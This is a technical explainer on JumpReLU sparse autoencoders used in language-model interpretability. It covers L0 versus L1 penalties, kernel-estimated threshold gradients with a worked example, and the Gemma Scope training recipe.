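# JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: training per-latent thresholds against an L0 penalty

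## What a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder is and why it has thresholds

A JumpReLU sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activations into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction has its own threshold, and the autoencoder uses the direction only when the evidence for it exceeds that threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the design in *Jumping Ahead* (July 2024). The same group then trained more than 400 of these autoencoders on the Gemma 2 family of open models and released them publicly (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). The main users are interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal activations.

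### Activations, dictionaries and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Reading an activation one coordinate at a time mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving features overlapping directions, and the overlap does limited harm as long as few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, principal component analysis and similar methods can't recover the features, because they return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and the dictionary of feature directions has to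 be larger than that.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a dictionary of this kind. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, with n entries, and f(x) is a list of M non-negative numbers, where M is much larger than n. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, M ranges from about 16,400 to about a million. Each number is the output of one hidden unit. Lieberum and colleagues call these units latents and reserve "feature" for concepts the language model itself may represent, because whether a given latent matches such a concept is an open question.

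Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix, a bias, and a column in the decoder matrix, which is its direction in the dictionary. The latent's pre-activation is the dot product of the activation and the encoder row, plus the bias. The activation function σ turns the pre-activation into the latent's output, which is zero for most latents on most tokens. The decoder multiplies each non-zero output by its latent's direction, then sums the results and a constant vector to get the reconstruction, x̂.

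### How researchers score one

A good SAE reconstructs the activation accurately using few latents. For a fixed dictionary size and training method, using fewer latents usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. L0 measures sparsity by counting the latents that fire on a token, and papers report its average over many tokens.

An SAE's reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, so it depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing the mean error by the mean error of always predicting the mean activation removes this dependence. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does only as well as predicting the mean.

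FVU counts every error equally, whether or not the language model uses the missing information. Delta LM loss measures more directly how much the errors affect the model's predictions. The researcher runs the language model, replaces the activation at one site with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how much the model's cross-entropy loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rises. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 2.543 for Gemma-7B on its own and 3.028 with a plain SAE of L0 28 inserted at layer 20, so the delta LM loss was about 0.49. The paper's tables also list "loss recovered", an older score that compares this rise with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. The SAE scores 97%, but this seems close to perfect only because zeroing the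 activation is so destructive that it raises the loss to 19.6.

Delta LM loss is safest for comparing SAEs at the same place in the same model. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was consistently higher for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than for the output of a single sub-layer, although FVU was roughly the same across these locations. They conjecture that even small errors in the residual stream do damage because later layers depend on it for all their input. Neither metric measures whether a latent corresponds to anything a person could name, and Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed metric for SAE quality.

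### Two faults of the plain design

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU as σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Their training loss was the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of σ's outputs, which is their sum because they are non-negative. The loss used L1 in place of L0 because the gradient of L0 is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly.

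Because feature directions overlap, other active features can give a latent a weak positive pre-activation even when the latent's own feature is absent. A ReLU passes any positive value through, so the latent fires for a feature that isn't there.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues work through a toy case in their paper on Gated SAEs. The activation's projection onto a latent's direction follows a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with no bias fires on half of the absent cases. Lowering the bias by 1 reduces that to about 16% and misses only about 2% of the present cases. But the ReLU then outputs only the amount by which the projection exceeds 1, so a projection of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling all outputs corrects that value, but 1.5 then comes out as 1 and 2.5 as 3. No choice of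 bias and scale gives both few false firings and correct sizes.

The authors offer this illustration as an aid to intuition and say nobody had tested it empirically. It also assumes that the feature is present half the time, which is probably far more often than a real feature would be. But the difficulty requires only that directions overlap somewhat and that a single number affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The authors speculate that this difficulty also explains the common observation that an SAE latent's strongest activations share a clear theme while its weakest ones are noisy. An L1 penalty adds very little to the loss for a false firing if the output is small.

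The second fault lies in the penalty. L1 charges for the size of an output as well as for its being non-zero, so training can lower the loss by making every output a little too small. Take a single latent whose direction has unit length and whose true size on some token is a. Training picks the output f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9. The penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, so weak ones lose proportionally more, and a feature smaller than λ/2 disappears. This is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived it for SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and point out that statisticians have long known the same effect in the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty.

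Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in SAEs with 2,048 latents, trained on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small open model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because an imperfect SAE produces short reconstructions even when it has no bias towards small outputs. The Gated SAE paper uses a cleaner measure, γ, defined so that multiplying the reconstructions by 1/γ gives the lowest error. An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. For plain SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, among the training runs that kept most of their latents alive, shrinkage got worse as the penalty got stronger, with γ falling from 0.87 at an L0 of 46 to 0.77 at an L0 of 10.

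Wright and Sharkey found that frequently firing latents needed more correction than rarely firing ones. The one-latent formula doesn't account for this, because it predicts that how often a feature occurs should make no difference.

One way to correct the shrinkage is to train with L1 and scale the outputs back up afterwards. Wright and Sharkey tried this by retraining the scale and the decoder without the penalty while keeping the encoder fixed. This removed only about 9% of the squared error and about 24% of the increase that the SAE caused in the language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The Gated SAE instead runs the encoder along two paths, one to decide which latents fire and one to decide how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. On a one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with a trained plain SAE to which they had added a learned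 rescaling and shift. The correction removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE, so most of the gain came from better encoder and decoder directions. Penalizing magnitudes therefore seems to harm the directions the SAE learns as well as shrink its outputs, which is a reason to avoid it during training.

### The threshold and the L0 loss

The JumpReLU function gives each latent a second number, a positive threshold θ:

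JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 if z ≤ θ

JumpReLU is often written as z · H(z − θ), where z is the pre-activation, θ is the threshold, and H is the Heaviside step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged. The name comes from the graph, which stays at zero until z reaches θ, then jumps to the height θ.

In the toy case, a threshold of 1 screens out as many false firings as lowering the bias by 1 did, but leaves projections of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 unchanged. For any latent, a ReLU with its bias lowered by θ fires on exactly the same inputs as the JumpReLU, but each of its outputs is too small by θ. The threshold therefore allows a high cutoff without shrinking the outputs, because the bias can be set to give accurate sizes while θ determines whether the latent fires. For a given encoder direction, it doesn't make the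 latent any better at distinguishing presence from absence.

A threshold alone would cure the leakage and leave the shrinkage, since an L1 penalty would still push outputs down. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also changed the penalty, in *Jumping Ahead*, and charged for L0 directly. The full loss on one activation is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in f(x), or equivalently the number of latents whose pre-activation exceeds their threshold. The sparsity coefficient λ is now the price of one more active latent, whatever its output.

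In the single-latent example with an L0 penalty, if the latent fires at its true size a, the squared error is zero and the loss is λ. If it does not fire, the loss is a². The loss is therefore minimized when the latent fires at its full size a if a² exceeds λ, and does not fire if a² is below λ. The table compares this with the L1 rule for λ = 0.2.

| True size a | Best output under L1 | Best output under L0 |
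|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

λ multiplies the size of the output in the L1 column and the number of active latents in the L0 column, so the same λ doesn't make the two penalties equally strict. Both penalties remove small values, but L1 also subtracts the same amount from every value that remains, while L0 leaves those values unchanged. In a real SAE, many latents overlap and the pre-activations are noisy, so no formula this simple gives the best threshold, and a separate one has to be learned for each latent.

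An L0 penalty also doesn't fall when latents' outputs shrink, as long as they stay above zero, because it only counts active latents. Under an L1 penalty, training could shrink every latent's output and lengthen its decoder direction to match. This would push the penalty towards zero without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents, so SAEs with a plain L1 penalty need a constraint on the length of their decoder directions.

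The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, because λ weighs a count against a squared error. Raw activation norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Lieberum and colleagues use unit normalisation, dividing the activations at each site by a constant that makes their mean squared norm equal to one. λ is then expressed as a share of the mean squared norm, and settings transfer more reliably between sites.

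The loss has one awkward property. Consider a latent with pre-activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three tokens:

- θ = 0.30: outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.9; the latent fires twice.
- θ = 0.31: outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.9; the latent fires twice.

As θ rises, the loss stays constant until θ reaches 0.5, where the second output drops to zero and the loss jumps. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero except at such jumps, where it doesn't exist, so ordinary gradient descent would leave every threshold at its starting value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead train the thresholds with a substitute gradient, which they compute from the tokens whose pre-activations are close to θ.

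### Where the function came from

The JumpReLU function is older than its use on language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, noticed that the hidden units of autoencoders trained on images developed large negative biases. Their explanation, which the SAE literature also reached ten years later, was that hidden units both select which directions take part in a reconstruction and supply their coefficients, and a negative bias that helps with selection harms the coefficients. Their remedy, truncated rectification (TRec), is the same function as JumpReLU. But they set the threshold by hand, at 1.0 for all units in most experiments, removed it at test time, and used no sparsity penalty.

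The name comes from Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), whose paper *JumpReLU* is about protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. They replaced the ReLUs in already trained networks because they expected a threshold to suppress the weak signals that such changes produce. In one network that had already been trained on adversarial images, the replacement raised accuracy under one type of attack from 60% to 70%. They too tuned the threshold on validation data, using one value for the whole network.

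SAEs with learned thresholds appeared in 2024. In *ProLU*, Taggart (2024) turned the encoder bias into a threshold, so that a latent passes its input unchanged once the input exceeds the size of the negative bias. The bias then has no true gradient, so Taggart trained it with two kinds of substitute gradient, still using an L1 penalty. ProLU beat plain SAEs, but Taggart was unsure why, and suggested that the substitute gradients might point more towards a low L0 than the L1 penalty does. Gated SAEs appeared at about the same time. Their usual form, in which the two encoder paths share directions, computes exactly a JumpReLU, but training sets the threshold indirectly through two biases and a scale. A few months later, *Jumping Ahead* combined the learned threshold with an L0 penalty, justified the substitute gradient, and described the result as a mild improvement on existing methods.

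Two other designs do not use a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents averages k per token but can vary between tokens.

JumpReLU remains in common use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the L1 design now serves mainly as a baseline, and that Gemma Scope 2, the collection for the Gemma 3 models, again consists of JumpReLU SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines JumpReLU and the L0 penalty in the same form as in 2024. A newer variant, BiJumpReLU, allows negative outputs. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives it two learned thresholds per latent, and the latent fires when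 its pre-activation is above the upper threshold or below the lower one.

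## How the thresholds receive a gradient

### Flat for one token, sloped on average

On the three tokens of the earlier example, moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 changed nothing. But SAE training uses billions of tokens, and on some of them the pre-activation will fall between 0.30 and 0.31. If this happens on 0.2% of tokens, raising θ from 0.30 to 0.31 switches the latent off on those tokens, which lowers the average L0 by 0.002 and changes the average squared error. So the loss averaged over all tokens depends on θ, and it has an ordinary derivative if the pre-activations have a smooth distribution.

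Averaging the per-token gradients in a batch normally gives a fair estimate of the gradient of the average loss, because differentiating and averaging can be done in either order. The order matters when the loss has a jump, because the per-token derivatives with respect to the threshold are practically all zero and average to zero however large the batch is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore average first. They derive a formula for the derivative of the expected loss, then look for a way to estimate it from a batch.

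### The slope of the expected loss

The derivation rests on a theorem about averages that contain a step function. Let X be a random activation, and let g(X) and f(X) be two numbers that depend on it. Define

A(θ) = E[f(X) · H(g(X) − θ)]

where E is the expected value over tokens and H is the Heaviside step function. A is the average of f, with zero in place of f on every token where g(X) is below θ. Its derivative is

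A′(θ) = −E[f(X) | g(X) = θ] · p(θ)

Here p is the probability density of g(X), and the vertical bar restricts the average to activations for which g(X) equals θ. The formula holds because, when θ rises by a small amount δ, the tokens with g(X) between θ and θ + δ stop contributing to A. They make up a share p(θ)·δ of all tokens, so A loses p(θ)·δ times the average of f on them.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove the theorem with integrals over the surface where g(x) = θ. Both integrals omit a factor of 1/‖∇g‖, but the omissions cancel, so the theorem is correct.

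To apply it, take one latent with pre-activation z and decoder direction d, and hold everything else fixed. Let r be the part of the activation that remains after subtracting the decoder's constant vector and the contributions of all the other latents. If the latent is off, the squared error is ‖r‖². If it is on, the squared error is ‖r − zd‖². Switching it on therefore lowers the error by

B = 2z d·r − z²‖d‖²

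and adds λ to the penalty. B is negative when firing makes the reconstruction worse. The loss is then

L = (a part that doesn't depend on θ) − (B − λ) · H(z − θ)

and the theorem, with B − λ as f and z as g, gives

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[B | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the same result in terms of the reconstruction error:

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ), with I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

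At the threshold z = θ, I equals B only if H(0), the value of the step function at its jump, is set to ½. B is then 2θ d·(r − ½θd), where r − ½θd is the reconstruction error that would remain if the latent contributed half of its output. Setting H(0) = ½ includes that half in x̂. Setting H(0) = 0 instead makes I overstate the benefit of firing by θ²‖d‖², and setting H(0) = 1 makes I understate it by the same amount.

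E[I | z = θ] is the average squared error that the latent removes on tokens where it only just fires. Subtracting λ, the penalty for each firing, gives the average net reduction in loss from those firings. If this difference is positive, so is the slope, and gradient descent lowers θ so that the latent fires more often. If it is negative, descent raises θ.

The density p(θ) measures how many tokens a small change in θ would affect. It scales the gradient without changing its sign. If the pre-activation never comes near θ, p(θ) is zero and the threshold stays where it is, even if a very different value would give a lower loss.

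Only tokens whose pre-activations are close to the threshold enter the formula. A latent's threshold will therefore rise if its weakest firings reduce reconstruction error by less than λ on average, even if its strong firings reduce it greatly.

### Two substitute derivatives

No batch is likely to contain a token whose pre-activation equals θ exactly, so the formula isn't usable as it stands. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate a density from a sample, and one of their standard solutions is to count the observations in a narrow window. For pre-activations z₁, …, z_N, the kernel density estimate at θ is

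p̂(θ) = (1/Nε) · Σ K((z_α − θ)/ε)

The kernel K is a non-negative weighting function centred on zero, with a total area of one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangle, with K(u) = 1 for u between −½ and ½ and zero elsewhere. The sum then counts the tokens whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold, so the bandwidth ε is the full width of this window.

Weighting each token in the window by its own I − λ turns the density estimate into an estimate of the whole gradient:

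(1/Nε) · Σ (I_α − λ) · K((z_α − θ)/ε)

This equals the estimated density times the average of I − λ over the tokens in the window, and these two factors correspond to those in the exact formula.

It would be possible to code this sum by hand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead get it from ordinary backpropagation by giving the two discontinuous functions made-up derivatives, which they mark with the symbol ð:

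ð/ðθ H(z − θ) = −(1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

ð/ðθ JumpReLU_θ(z) = −(θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

The exact derivatives with respect to θ, in the generalised sense that allows for jumps, are infinitely narrow spikes at z = θ. The spike has an area of −1 for the step function and −θ for JumpReLU, whose output drops from θ to 0 when the threshold rises past the pre-activation. The substitute derivatives spread the same areas over a window of width ε. The forward pass still uses the exact functions, so every latent is either fully on or fully off during training.

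The chain rule shows that these substitutes produce the weighted sum. The threshold affects the squared error through the latent's output, and the derivative of the squared error with respect to that output is −2d·(x − x̂), which equals −I/θ. Multiplying by the substitute derivative of JumpReLU gives

(−I/θ) · (−(θ/ε) · K) = I · K/ε

The L0 term contributes λ times the substitute derivative of the step function, or −λ · K/ε. Adding this to the reconstruction term's contribution and averaging over a batch of N tokens gives exactly the kernel estimate of the threshold gradient.

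This identity holds for any batch, bandwidth and valid kernel, but the kernel estimate only approximates the true slope. A wide window adds bias to the estimate, and a narrow one adds noise. The shape of the kernel seems to matter little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried other common kernels on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found no obvious benefit over the rectangle. The SAEs for Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* still use a kernel bandwidth, so the method has changed little in two years.

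### A batch worked by hand

In this example, a latent has θ = 0.10, ε = 0.04 and λ = 0.008, its direction d has unit length, and the batch contains five tokens. The window runs from 0.08 to 0.12. The example assumes that the rest of the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, so only the latent's pre-activation times d is left to reconstruct.

| Pre-activation | Latent fires? | In the window? | I | Contribution, (I − λ)·K |
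|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | no | no | – | 0 |
| 0.03 | no | no | – | 0 |
| 0.09 | no | yes | 0.018 | +0.010 |
| 0.11 | yes | yes | 0 | −0.008 |
| 0.30 | yes | no | – | 0 |

On the token at 0.09 the latent is off, so the reconstruction is short by 0.09 along d, and I = 2 × 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.018. On the token at 0.11 the latent is on and the reconstruction is perfect, so I = 0 and only the L0 penalty term remains. The contributions add up to 0.002. Dividing by Nε = 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 gives a gradient of +0.010, so gradient descent lowers θ.

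Computing the loss directly confirms the direction. If θ falls below 0.09, the latent starts to fire on the token at 0.09, which removes 0.0081 of squared error but adds 0.008 of L0 penalty, so the loss falls by 0.0001. If θ rises above 0.11, the latent stops firing on the token at 0.11, which removes 0.008 of penalty but adds 0.0121 of squared error, so the loss rises by 0.0041.

The example also shows why the convention H(0) = ½ doesn't need to be coded explicitly. x̂ contains none of the latent's output just below the threshold and all of it just above, so averaging over a symmetric window includes about half. Here the average I is 0.009, while the exact value at the threshold is θ² = 0.010, because of the window's width.

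Half of the useful information comes from tokens on which the latent is off. If an implementation saved time by computing gradients only for latents that fired, it would omit the token at 0.09. The estimate would then be −0.008/0.2 = −0.04, and gradient descent would raise the threshold when it should lower it. The implementation therefore also has to include latents whose pre-activations are just below their thresholds.

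In their pseudocode, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of θ, which keeps the threshold positive and multiplies its gradient by θ. They also pass the pre-activations through a ReLU before applying the threshold, to keep negative ones out of the estimate when θ is smaller than ε/2 and the window reaches below zero.

In the code as written, however, the ReLU moves every negative pre-activation to zero, which lies inside the window whenever θ is below ε/2. All of those tokens then enter the estimate, mostly with a contribution close to −λ, and push θ up strongly. In practice, this probably puts a floor of about ε/2 under the thresholds. Masking out negative pre-activations would remove that floor, so anyone porting the code should decide whether they want it.

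### Where a threshold comes to rest

Under the assumptions of the worked batch, d·r equals θ for a token exactly at the threshold, and the benefit of firing is 2θ² − θ² = θ². The expected gradient is then

∂E[L]/∂θ = (θ² − λ) · p(θ)

The gradient is zero at θ = √λ, negative below that value and positive above it, so descent moves the threshold towards √λ. For λ = 0.008 this is about 0.089, which is why the batch lowered a threshold of 0.10. The density cancels out when solving for this value, so in this ideal case a common latent and a rare one would end up with the same threshold, though plain gradient descent would take longer to get the rare one there.

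The resting point matches the single-latent example under an L0 penalty, where the latent should fire if its squared size exceeds λ. The same rule has long been used in signal processing, where it is called hard thresholding. The iterative hard thresholding algorithm fits a signal by least squares with a penalty of λ for every non-zero coefficient. At each step it improves the fit, then sets to zero every coefficient whose size is at or below a cutoff proportional to √λ, leaving the others unchanged. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) gives the rule in this form for models of the visual cortex.

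*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the SAE encoder from the standard iterative method for sparse coding by starting from zero, stopping after one step and replacing the fixed matrices with learned ones. The penalty determines the encoder's activation function. An L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU, and an L0 penalty on non-negative outputs gives JumpReLU. The JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) if the squared error is multiplied by ½, as it is in the paper, and √λ otherwise.

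A single step gives the exact answer only if the directions don't overlap. In a real SAE they do, and the resting point moves. Let c be the average of d·r on tokens with z = θ, that is, how much of the latent's direction is really left to explain when the pre-activation equals the threshold. With a unit direction, the threshold rests where

2θc − θ² = λ

In the ideal case, c equals θ. If interference from other features inflates the weak pre-activations so that c is only three quarters of θ, the resting point becomes √(2λ), about 41% higher than in the ideal case. If c is half of θ or less, the marginal firings remove no error, and gradient descent keeps raising the threshold until it reaches more reliable pre-activations. Latents therefore need different thresholds even when they all have the same penalty λ.

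*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the thresholds of trained JumpReLU SAEs rose as L0 rose. The rule θ = √λ suggests the opposite, because a lower λ lets more latents fire and should also lower the thresholds. The encoder biases rose with L0 too, and the paper suggests that the higher thresholds may partly offset them.

The resting condition shows how that could happen. Suppose the pre-activation exceeds what is left to explain by a fixed offset b, so that c = θ − b. The threshold then rests at b + √(b² + λ). This is 0.089 with λ = 0.008 and no offset, but 0.117 with λ = 0.002 and an offset of 0.05, so the threshold can be higher even when λ is lower. This doesn't prove that biases caused the trend, but it makes √λ a poor guide to the thresholds of a finished SAE. √λ is more useful for checking whether λ, θ and the scale of the activations are roughly compatible.

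### Why the encoder and decoder get no sparsity gradient

The L0 term depends only on whether each pre-activation exceeds its threshold, so it involves the encoder and the thresholds but not the decoder. Raising a latent's encoder bias makes it fire on more tokens, just as lowering its threshold would. The expected L0 therefore has a non-zero gradient with respect to the encoder as well.

In threshold-only training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues deliberately define substitute derivatives for the threshold θ but not for the pre-activation. In their pseudocode, the backward pass of the step function returns zero for the pre-activation. The backward pass of JumpReLU returns the ordinary slope, one above the threshold and zero below it, with no term for the jump. The encoder therefore receives a gradient for how strongly an active latent should fire, but no direct gradient for whether it should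 fire.

The theorem also shows what is missing. For the encoder bias, the omitted part of the expected gradient is

(λ − E[I | z = θ]) · p(θ)

This is the threshold's own gradient with the sign reversed, so it vanishes once the threshold is at rest, and its absence probably does little harm there. For the encoder row, the omitted part is

E[(λ − I) · x | z = θ] · p(θ)

This gradient need not vanish, because it weights each activation by how much firing on it lowers or raises the loss. Gradient descent would therefore turn the encoder row towards the borderline activations on which firing lowers the loss and away from those on which it raises the loss. A single threshold can only accept or reject all of these activations together.

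Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is not necessarily a problem that the encoder and decoder get no gradient from the L0 penalty, because they can train for reconstruction while the thresholds control sparsity. They compare this with TopK SAEs, whose weights also train on reconstruction alone because the activation function enforces sparsity.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents at k. In a JumpReLU SAE, the sparsity penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder can push more pre-activations over them without being penalized. If it does, L0 rises until the thresholds increase to compensate. Anthropic's later variant also sends the sparsity gradient to the other parameters.

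Because of the omission, the full update isn't the gradient of the expected loss, and it generally isn't the gradient of any function. The threshold's update contains the term −λ·p(θ), and p(θ) changes when the encoder changes. If both updates came from one function, the encoder's update would need a matching term in λ, which it lacks. So the usual guarantee that small enough steps lower the loss holds for the thresholds, to the extent that the kernel estimate is accurate, but not for the full set of parameters.

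### Straight-through estimation before JumpReLU

The practice of replacing a useless derivative with a made-up one goes back to the perceptron of the 1950s, according to Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. The perceptron's learning rule treats a unit with a yes-or-no output as if it passed its input straight through. Geoffrey Hinton extended the method to networks with several layers in a 2012 lecture. The name "straight-through estimator" comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*.

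Bengio and colleagues called the straight-through method "clearly a biased estimator" and noted that even the sign of its gradient is reliable only for a single layer. They tested it in a classifier of handwritten digits, where 2,000 gates switched parts of the network on and off and each gate was open about 10% of the time. The version with straight-through gates still had the lowest test error of the seven they compared, 1.39%, against 1.60% with ordinary rectifier gates.

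The original estimator would not be useful for JumpReLU thresholds because it treats the step function as the identity. The L0 term would then contribute −λ to the threshold's gradient on every token, including tokens whose pre-activation is far from θ. The window restricts the gradient to the tokens that a small change in θ would affect.

Windows were also used before 2024. Yin and colleagues describe one that Hubara and colleagues used in 2016 for networks whose activations are all +1 or −1. The backward pass replaces the derivative of the sign function with 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and with 0 elsewhere. This rectangle has the same form as the JumpReLU substitute with a bandwidth of 2, but it is twice as high because the sign function jumps by 2 instead of 1.

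Yin and colleagues were also among the first to explain why such gradients work. They studied a two-layer network with binary activations and normally distributed inputs, and compared the expected substitute gradient with the true gradient of the expected loss. When the substitute was the derivative of a ReLU or a clipped ReLU, the two gradients never pointed in opposing directions, and small steps lowered the expected loss. When it was the derivative of the identity function, training could become unstable near some local minima.

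They found similar results in larger networks. For an image classifier with 4-bit activations, accuracy was 54% with the identity as the substitute, 87% with the ReLU and 91% with the ReLU with a ceiling. When they resumed training from the two better solutions with the identity instead, the loss rose, even at a tiny learning rate. The choice of substitute can therefore decide whether a run succeeds, and a substitute that suits one discontinuous function may fail on another.

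For the thresholds alone, the JumpReLU result is stronger than the one Yin and colleagues proved, because the average substitute gradient approaches the true slope itself as the window narrows, and the inputs don't have to be normally distributed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge the related idea and note that the earlier work doesn't connect it to kernel density estimation.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, made an L0 penalty trainable in a different way. They wanted to remove weights from a network, so their penalty counted non-zero weights rather than active latents. They rejected the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased. Instead, they multiplied each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gate's distribution. To let a gate be exactly zero, they stretched a distribution on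 the interval from 0 to 1 slightly past both ends, then clipped values outside the interval to 0 or 1. The probability that a gate is non-zero has a simple formula, so the expected L0 has an exact derivative.

Both methods smooth a count by taking an expectation. Louizos and colleagues add noise with a known density, which makes their network behave randomly during training. In a JumpReLU SAE, the randomness comes from the variety of tokens in the data, so the forward pass needs no added noise. However, the density of the pre-activations is unknown, so training has to estimate it.

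*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "straight-through" has several meanings in the literature and that a substitute gradient can approximate the true gradient of a noisy network. For the L0 term of a JumpReLU SAE, if each threshold were drawn uniformly from within ε/2 of θ, the rectangular substitute would exactly equal the derivative of the expected L0 on a token.

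Researchers in finance had already used kernels to handle discontinuities. *Kernel Estimation of the Greeks for Options with Discontinuous Payoffs* (Liu and Hong, 2011) estimates how option prices respond to market conditions. An option that pays a fixed sum if a share ends above a set price poses the same problem as a latent that fires above a threshold. A tiny change in the set price almost never changes the payoff on any one simulated path, but it does change the average payoff. The jump again contributes a conditional expectation times a density to the derivative, and this product is estimated with a kernel.

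*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) handles a similar boundary term without a window. When the boundary is flat and the noise has a known distribution, one can sample on the boundary itself. An SAE latent's boundary between firing and not firing is also flat, because the pre-activation is a linear function of the activation. But the activations come from a language model, so one cannot choose to sample them on the boundary. The nearest substitute is to use those that fall close to it.

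### Noise and stability

The gradient estimate can be correct on average and still be very noisy on any one batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 tokens and a bandwidth of 0.001, so the expected number of tokens in a latent's window is 4,096 × 0.001 × p(θ), or about 4.1 times the density. Suppose a latent has a positive pre-activation on 1% of tokens, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Its density is then 0.02, so a token lands in the window in about one batch out of twelve, and the threshold's gradient is zero in the other eleven.

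A single token's gradient is also a poor guide to which direction the threshold should move. When the threshold is at its ideal value and the window is narrow, a token just below the threshold has I ≈ 2λ and contributes +λ, while a token just above it has I ≈ 0 and contributes −λ. These contributions average to the correct gradient of zero only over many tokens. Training therefore depends on small steps and a long run, so that the errors can cancel. They evidently cancel well enough in practice, since SAEs trained this way matched or beat Gated and TopK SAEs on reconstruction in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B.

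Learning the thresholds can also destabilize the rest of the network. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design that freezes its thresholds for the first 40,000 or 80,000 steps, depending on the language model. At one site, where the activations had an unusually wide range, training collapsed soon after the thresholds began to move. In the full-width run, the loss rose above three times its earlier level a median of eight steps after the thresholds unfroze, and it stayed there. The instability developed through dead latents, and periodically resetting the thresholds of revived latents suppressed it. A standard JumpReLU SAE has a different design and may not fail in the same way, but the timing is a reason to monitor the first steps after any threshold freeze closely.

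## Running the training: the Gemma Scope recipe step by step

Noise in the threshold gradients averages out only over many small steps. Google DeepMind used the same settings for hundreds of long training runs for Gemma Scope, which it released on 31 July 2024. It kept most of those settings for the successor collection.

### Why DeepMind chose JumpReLU

Lieberum and colleagues give two reasons for choosing JumpReLU. In their own comparisons, it reconstructed activations slightly better than TopK and Gated SAEs at the same L0. Unlike TopK, it also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

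JumpReLU also takes little compute. It compares each pre-activation with one threshold, while TopK has to rank all the latents on every token. The difference matters more when a dictionary is split across several chips, as all but the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries were. Each chip can apply thresholds to its own latents without data from the others, but a full ranking needs data from every chip. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a TopK shortcut in which each chip picks the largest pre-activations among its own latents, so latents on different chips are never compared with each other.

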